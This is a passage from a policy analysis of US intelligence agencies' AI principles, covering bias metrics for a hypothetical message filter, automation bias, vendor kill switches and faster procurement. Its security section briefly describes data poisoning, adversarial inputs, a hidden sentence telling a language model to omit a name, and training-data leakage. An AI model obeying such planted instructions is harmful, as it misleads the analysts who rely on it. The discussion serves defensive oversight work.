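| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, about 0.9%, are correct. The filter misclassifies a small share of messages, but there are so many irrelevant messages that false alerts far outnumber correct ones.

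Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of this filter. It classifies 99% of messages correctly, but a filter that flagged nothing would be right 99.99% of the time. This is why the Framework includes a question about which performance metrics suit a system, with precision and recall among its examples. Recall, the share of relevant messages that the filter catches, is 90%. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 0.9%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to just under 1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%.

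The filter is still useful for sorting. It cuts the number of messages to review by 99%, and a flagged message is about 90 times as likely to be relevant as one picked at random. But a single alert is very poor evidence against a person. The lowest step on ICD 203's scale of likelihood terms for analysts, "remote" or "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, and the chance that a flagged message is relevant is just below that range. If the agency automatically kept every flagged message, or passed on the senders' names, nearly everyone affected would have written nothing of interest.

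The overall figures can also hide undesired bias. Suppose a tenth of the irrelevant messages are in a dialect the filter handles poorly, and it wrongly flags 5.5% of those but 0.5% of the others. The total is still 9,999 false alerts, and every number in the table stays the same. Yet messages in the dialect account for 55% of the false alerts, and an irrelevant message in the dialect is 11 times as likely to trigger one as any other irrelevant message. A team would have to break down the errors by group to find this bias. The Framework's definition gives a reason to do so, but none of its questions clearly requires it.

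### How the meaning of "bias" has moved

The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* set out five principles in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "equitable", the department promised deliberate steps to minimise "unintended bias", a slightly different term for the problem.

ICD 505 adopts the Pentagon's term, "unintended" bias, in place of the Framework's "undesired" bias. If a designer knowingly uses religion as a shortcut for suspicion, the resulting bias is harmful but intended. The Framework's definition covers this bias, but ICD 505's rules on unintended bias arguably do not. The directive separately prohibits "unlawful discriminatory bias", so the remaining gap is deliberate bias that is harmful but lawful. This gap is widest for foreigners abroad, though the directive's clause on adherence to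 the Framework may fill it.

The original ICD 505 required the IC's chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility to ensure that AI complied with laws and policies on non-discrimination and accessibility, and to help coordinate work on unintended bias. After President Trump's January 2025 orders against diversity programmes, ODNI deleted every mention of the post. It also withdrew ICD 110, its general directive on diversity.

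The deletions left the rules on bias intact. The amended directive still describes reducing unintended bias as "critical" to adopting AI and still prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias. Elements must still look for unintended bias, tell users how to report it and respond to biased outputs. The data and civil liberties officers still coordinate the work. However, the deletions removed from the directive the one official whose stated task was compliance with non-discrimination law, and ODNI did not reassign that task there.

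In December 2025, Congress added rules on testing AI and on public models in classified environments. Under a note to the statute, in PolicyRisk's copy, these rules cannot be read as authorizing IC staff to direct a vendor "to alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint". The note does not prohibit such a direction, and it covers only the two new subsections, so an official could still claim authority from another source. Congress also kept "fairness" on the list of qualities that the testing standards must cover, so it evidently did not regard testing for fairness as favouring a viewpoint.

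Section 2(d) of NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 2026, bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias". The memorandum defines 11 other terms but not this one. Read narrowly, the ban resembles ICD 203's long-standing rule against shaping analysis to suit an agenda or policy viewpoint, and few people would object to it. But an official who read it broadly could treat efforts to equalise error rates between groups as ideological and stop them. Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, on "woke AI", gives some support to the broad reading. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of the language models that agencies buy, although it allowed exceptions for national security systems.

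The narrow reading is better for the IC. Comparing the filter's error rates across dialects is a measurement, and the statute, which refers to fairness, outranks a memorandum. But the vagueness could influence vendors. Under section 3(b) of NSPM-11, agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with waivers of up to a year. A company that cannot tell what counts as ideological bias has a strong incentive to produce whatever current officials consider neutral, even if nobody tells it to.

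### What "tempering" requires

Under the fourth principle, "Human-Centered Development and Use", the IC will use AI to strengthen national security and its partnerships "by tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment". This wording implies that an AI's output is advice for a person to weigh before anyone relies on it.

The sentence continues with "especially when" an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties. "Especially" means that judgment matters most in those cases but has some role in others. The sentence doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The Framework makes this explicit by including the question of "at what points, if any", the decision process requires a human. The answer depends on the assessed risk, because the IC's uses of AI range from basic office tasks to highly sensitive analysis.

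This is a reasonable position. Nobody could read the 989,911 messages that the hypothetical filter does not flag, and a rule requiring it would just lead people to sign for messages they had not read. The drawback is that everything depends on the agency's own risk assessment.

The trigger is also oddly narrow in one respect. Foreigners abroad have little protection under the US Constitution, so a mistake that led to a missile strike on the wrong house overseas might not count as a deprivation of constitutional rights. The Framework would clearly cover such a strike, because it calls for individual human involvement and accountability where AI could have "significant consequences", and gives the loss of constitutional rights only as an example.

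### The power to reject a finding and the power to stop a system

Section D.6 of ICD 505, headed "Centricity of IC Personnel", turns the principle into binding rules. AI "must enable and enhance" the decisions of staff, who remain responsible for the analysis and outcomes they derive from it. They must understand the appropriate use of each AI they work with and be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its recommendations and findings "when appropriate".

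This last rule gives staff a power without obliging them to use it, so an analyst who accepts every output does not clearly breach it. But an element would arguably violate D.6 if it gave analysts ten seconds per alert and no access to the original message, because they could not meaningfully review anything. The wording suits software that gives advice better than software that acts. If an AI agent has already sent a query to a foreign partner, rejecting its finding does not recall the query.

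The Pentagon's "governable" principle deals with this problem more directly. It requires the department to design AI with the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The IC's six principles contain nothing similar. An analyst can reject a bad finding, but the system keeps running for everybody else unless someone can deactivate it. The difference partly reflects the two missions, because the need for an off switch is more obvious in a weapon than in a translation tool. That explanation was more convincing in 2020, before software agents could carry out long tasks by themselves.

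The gap is now smaller. NSA and other intelligence agencies within the Defense Department fall under both sets of principles. NSPM-11 also requires all national security agencies to adopt AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", presumably including switching it off.

### Whether reviewers rely on AI too much

Human judgment tempers AI only if people exercise it. Researchers call the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output "automation bias". It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

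*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told that the adviser had been extensively tested in some rounds and was still being tested in others.

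Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. The study's summary statistics give higher rates, 14% and 23%, with a similar gap. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, whereas the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. The researchers concluded that cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggested that training might be the reason.

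That is encouraging for the IC, but cadets are not working analysts, and spotting a wing shape in seconds differs from weighing evidence for a week. The study also cannot isolate the effect of training, because it surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became far more familiar in between.

Other research suggests that the design of the job matters as much as the person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An element that wants analysts to use their power under D.6 should therefore make rejecting a finding as easy as accepting it.

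Experts with a stake in the result may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on work that matched their own. This is a small collection, but it is a good reason not to assume that analysts will behave like paid online workers. But the analysts' advantage depends on keeping their skills. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, advised the US Air Force to plan for the loss of analytic skills as AI takes over some of the work.

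People can also trust a system too little. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. As Kahn and colleagues recount, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The Framework allows for cases like this, where human judgment makes the outcome worse, by including a question about what biases an accountable human might introduce.

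The message filter would probably produce both kinds of error. At one minute per alert, its 10,089 alerts would take 168 hours to review, or a full day's work for 21 people. A reviewer who sees more than 100 false alerts for each true one will learn to dismiss alerts, including some of the 90 relevant messages. Even very good reviewers, who kept 90% of the true alerts and only 2% of the false ones, would pass on 81 relevant messages and about 200 irrelevant ones. Fewer than three in ten of the messages they passed on would be relevant, so a customer who was told that an analyst had confirmed a message would be badly misled.

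The ten messages the filter misses never reach a reviewer. Spot checks would hardly help, since a random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would have about a 1% chance of containing any of them. The agency would learn more by planting messages it knows are relevant and counting how many the filter misses and how many of the rest the reviewers miss.

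## Security and resilience, and the use of science and technology

An intelligence agency has to assume that somebody will try to fool an AI system such as the message filter. The fifth principle, "Secure and Resilient", addresses that problem. In it, the Intelligence Community promises to develop and employ best practices for "maximizing reliability, security, and accuracy", and to use security best practices to "build resilience and minimize potential for adversarial influence".

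Both promises are to follow best practice, so an agency that does so and is still fooled has kept them. But best practice changes as researchers discover new attacks, so an agency that tested a model properly in 2020 and never again no longer keeps them.

### How AI systems fail

Data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, is one of the failures the principle is meant to prevent but does not list. A foreign intelligence service might post thousands of pictures of missile launchers labelled as farm machinery, hoping that an agency will train a model on them.

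Another kind of attack manipulates the model's input rather than the model itself. A pattern painted on a vehicle can make image software miss the vehicle, and a sentence hidden in a document can instruct a language model to leave a name out of its summary.

Models can also leak their training data. The law student Feldman (2026) explains in *The Collection Fallacy* that models sometimes memorise and repeat passages, especially text that appears often or is statistically unusual. A rare code name in a secret cable could be unusual in this way.

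Drift needs no enemy, because the world changes and the model does not. The Framework's questions deal with these failures unevenly:

| Failure | Closest questions in the Framework |
|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | Has the team documented where the data came from, and which version of the model learned from it? |
| Misleading inputs | Has the team considered ways to make the AI more robust to attack, and tested the layers of its software for threats? |
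| Leaked training data | Does combining data create new classification risks? (No question mentions leakage by name.) |
| Drift | Has the team accounted for drift, and how much is acceptable? |

The question about robustness is weak, since a team could truthfully answer "yes" after considering some defences and rejecting them all. The Framework also predates AI agents. In October, NSA (2026) and other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which an agent takes significant actions its user did not intend.

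The questions about versions are stronger. The Intelligence Community wants an auditor to be able to tell which version of a model was in use at any moment, which data it drew on and what it produced. Suppose an agency learns in November that someone poisoned a batch of its training images in March. If it has good records, it can find and correct the reports that relied on the affected versions instead of having to doubt every report since March.

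Periodic review is the Framework's main defence against drift, which can be hard to see. Suppose the filter's targets adopt new slang, and it now catches 60 of the 100 relevant messages instead of 90. The number of alerts falls from 10,089 to 10,059, but the number of false alerts could easily vary by more than that. Reviewers might notice fewer useful messages, but they could reasonably conclude that the targets were sending fewer messages.

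The targets might also have changed their slang on purpose. The Framework includes a question about how the accountable human will respond to a loss of accuracy, whether or not an adversary caused it. Each team chooses its own review interval and must document it.

### What ICD 505 and the statute add

ODNI turned some of these questions into duties in ICD 505. Elements must test their AI for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or at intervals they choose "to maintain necessary performance". They must also give the IC's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of any expected change to their AI that could seriously disrupt another element's work. This notice is useful when one agency's model supplies data to another's.

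The directive does less to address deliberate attacks, and it does not require anyone to test how AI systems withstand them. Staff may use "malicious techniques" against their own element's AI, for example as a test, only if the element's chief AI officer has approved them in advance. This rule protects working systems from unauthorised experiments.

ICD 505 is strictest about leaks of classified data. If a model could reasonably reveal or recreate such data, staff must by default classify all its output at the highest level of any data it has been exposed to. Suppose an agency trains a translation model on foreign newspapers and one set of top secret cables, and decides that the model could leak the cables. Its translation of tomorrow's newspaper would be top secret by default, although staff could mark it lower if established classification guidance supported that.

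This default protects secrets but makes the model much less useful, which gives an agency an incentive to conclude that the model cannot leak them. The directive told the IC's chief AI officer to develop guidelines for making that judgment.

Congress, by contrast, told the DNI what IC policies should contain. Section 3334m, in PolicyRisk's copy, calls for minimum guidelines on evaluating models. Its examples include continuous monitoring, conditions for retraining or retiring a model, and tests for attacks on a system's "availability, integrity, or privacy". Poisoned data and misleading inputs damage integrity, leaks damage privacy, and an attack that shuts a system down damages availability. However, the words "such as by" introduce these examples, so a DNI could argue that the guidelines need not cover attack tests.

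The December 2025 amendments are firmer. Agency heads must now track and evaluate the performance of their AI, including its safety and trustworthiness, whether they bought it or built it. The IC's chief AI officer, or another officer the DNI designates, must set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". A model that translates foreign news, for example, would need less testing than one that ranks people for surveillance. Congress named translation and recognising objects in images as common uses for the standards to cover, but it did not mention AI agents or set a deadline for the standards.

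In one case Congress, rather than the agencies, made the decision about adversarial influence. It ordered the DNI to write standards requiring the removal of the Chinese application DeepSeek from the IC's national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security purposes.

### NSPM-11 and the vendor's off switch

Under the "assurance" pillar of NSPM-11, the White House requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A robust system keeps performing in varied conditions, including ones its designers did not intend. This is a stricter requirement than accuracy in a trial, because a system that finds launchers in clear weather may fail in smoke. "Steerability" means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and the 2020 principle has no equivalent.

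EPIC's description of NSPM-11 as removing guardrails is fair for the Biden administration's limits on use, but the memorandum is more specific about testing than the Principles are. It gave the DNI, the NSA's director and other officials until 3 October 2026 to develop baseline security practices and submit standard test methods for review. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The memorandum calls for publishing the test methods only "where appropriate", so some may stay secret.

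The most contentious part of the pillar concerns vendors. Agencies must ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no one can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Stan (2026), in *Trump signs NSPM-11 to rush AI into military, block China*, called this a ban on vendor kill switches and reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren had demanded hearings on safety gaps.

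The demand makes sense as a security measure. If an agency can reach a model only through a company's servers, the company or anyone who breaks into its systems can cut off the agency's access during an operation. The rule on modifications also helps with version control, since an agency cannot know which version produced a report if the vendor changes the model without notice.

But under the ban, a company that finds a dangerous flaw in its model could no longer withdraw the model remotely, and would have to persuade the agency to act. The company would also lose a way to enforce limits on use, like those that Anthropic wanted to keep in its contract.

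The memorandum lets agencies meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause can forbid a company from switching off a system, but the company may still be able to do it. To remove that ability, an agency would probably have to run its own copy of the model on computers it controls, and maintain and secure that copy itself. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the pillars to become contract requirements.

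### What "rigor" requires

Under the sixth principle, "Informed by Science and Technology", the Intelligence Community will "apply rigor" by working both internally and with the wider scientific and technology communities to use research advances and best practices from the public and private sectors.

The word "utilize" means that agencies must apply research as well as consult researchers. Suppose university researchers publish a new way to extract training data from language models. An agency could engage with them by inviting them to give a talk, but to keep the promise it would also have to try the method on its own models and fix any weaknesses it finds. The principle does not require an agency to publish its results, take the advice it receives or let outsiders review its work.

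Agencies need this outside knowledge because commercial firms build the leading models. According to Feldman, most of the commercial models the IC acquires are black boxes, meaning the agency receives a finished model and cannot see its training data. The company that made the model and the researchers who study it are best placed to know its weaknesses, but the company also wants to sell it.

The Intelligence Community anticipated this conflict of interest when it wrote the Framework. The Framework's questions cover the risks of a third party's "assumptions, motives, and methodologies", the limits that arise when a company claims its methods are proprietary, and the minimum information an agency needs before approving an AI. The last question implies that an agency should sometimes refuse to buy. Congress has since strengthened the agencies' position by requiring minimum documentation for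 third-party systems and model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary information.

Engagement with companies can also produce better tests. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the government's new voluntary programme for testing companies' models. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Because the programme is voluntary, a company with a weak model can stay out.

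### The interim guidance on foundation models

The *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) on acquiring and using foundation models is the IC's main public text on commercial models. Government lawyers wrote it to explain how existing rules on data about US persons apply to these models, and it cites the Principles as one of the documents that supplement those rules. It has little to do with testing for attacks.

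Acquiring a model does not generally count as "collecting" the personal data in its training set. It may count if the agency can recover that data in its original form and has the authority and intent to do so. Agencies should review the training data as far as is "reasonable and practicable", and should acquire a model only if its value outweighs the risks they cannot reduce. If a prompt returns information new to the agency, and staff save or use it, they should presume they have collected it.

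The rules become stricter when an agency trains a model further on its own intelligence. The agency must then follow its Attorney General guidelines, including any rules on querying, keeping and sharing the data. Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for a model. The Defense Department's guidelines, for example, generally let its agencies keep unevaluated information about US persons for at most five years. As with the clearance files, deleting a document on time does not remove its influence from a model. Only retraining reliably removes it. Feldman expects cautious lawyers to avoid the problem by buying commercial models that the agency can neither inspect nor adapt. Engaging with industry under the sixth principle would then weaken the security called for in the fifth.

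Feldman is right about deletion, but his conclusion that agencies "will be unable" to train models themselves goes too far. It rests on a prediction about lawyers, and he cites no agency that abandoned a project for this reason. One of his own examples is Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that Scale AI trained further on military doctrine, humanitarian law and IC guides. That material probably contains little personal data. Further training also starts from a company's model, so the agency still relies on vendors.

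He would exempt models from the database rules if agencies could show that the models do not memorise personal data, and if they had also attacked the models in tests and filtered their outputs. This would reward agencies for the testing they promise in the fifth principle. But he concedes that none of these safeguards is perfect, and one leaked name could do serious harm.

The guidance's current status is uncertain. No revision had been publicly issued by July 2026, according to Feldman, despite a promise to review the guidance every six months. The guidance relies heavily on the withdrawn companion framework to NSM-25, and it could count as "associated guidance" under NSPM-11. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page still listed the guidance in November. Executive Order 12333 and the Attorney General guidelines apply regardless of its status.

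### Faster adoption at the CIA

John Ratcliffe, who approved the Principles as DNI and now heads the CIA, said on 30 June 2026 that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). His goal was to complete most acquisitions within six months. He said the CIA had made nearly 400 acquisitions in half a year, but did not say how many involved AI.

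A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact. The Directorate of Digital Innovation has become the Directorate of Mission Systems, and has given up offensive cyber operations and open-source work to concentrate on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. Amazon, which has a commercial interest, says the CIA will also use its programme offering up to $1 billion in credits to intelligence agencies that move work to its cloud. Collins (2026) reported in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* that the NSA is also reorganising and plans a mission centre for AI.

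"We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology," Ratcliffe said, because none exists. The CIA would take "smart risks", experiment and adjust its approach as it went.

This can reasonably be seen as the sixth principle in practice. An agency that takes three years to approve a model is not using advances in research, because companies will have replaced the model several times by then. Old software can also be a security risk. Ratcliffe was also right that no technology is free of risk, and the Framework does not require it to be, since it calls for tests "commensurate with foreseeable risks".

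Rapid adoption could reduce the testing promised under the fifth principle. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described NSPM-11 as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting adoption first, and the memorandum's deadlines support that description. Agencies had until 3 October to update their purchasing rules for "rapid onboarding" of advanced models. The standard test methods were due for review the same day, so agencies had to plan for faster buying before anyone had approved the tests.

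Ratcliffe did not say in his speech whether the six-month goal includes the security assessment. If it does, the CIA now has to finish the whole process in less time than the assessment alone used to take. If it does not, the process could still take 15 months. He described the change as cutting "red tape" but did not say whether the CIA also dropped any tests.

Fixing problems later is sensible for a clumsy translation tool, which staff can replace, but a poor way to deal with a model that leaks a source's name, because the leak can't be undone. Faster buying is safest when the tests are ready before the model arrives. Congress ordered standards in 2025 for secure testing environments that could make this possible, but the IC has to build and staff those environments. DNI Jay Clayton is ultimately responsible for the standards. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White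 House AI czar* that Clayton also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October.
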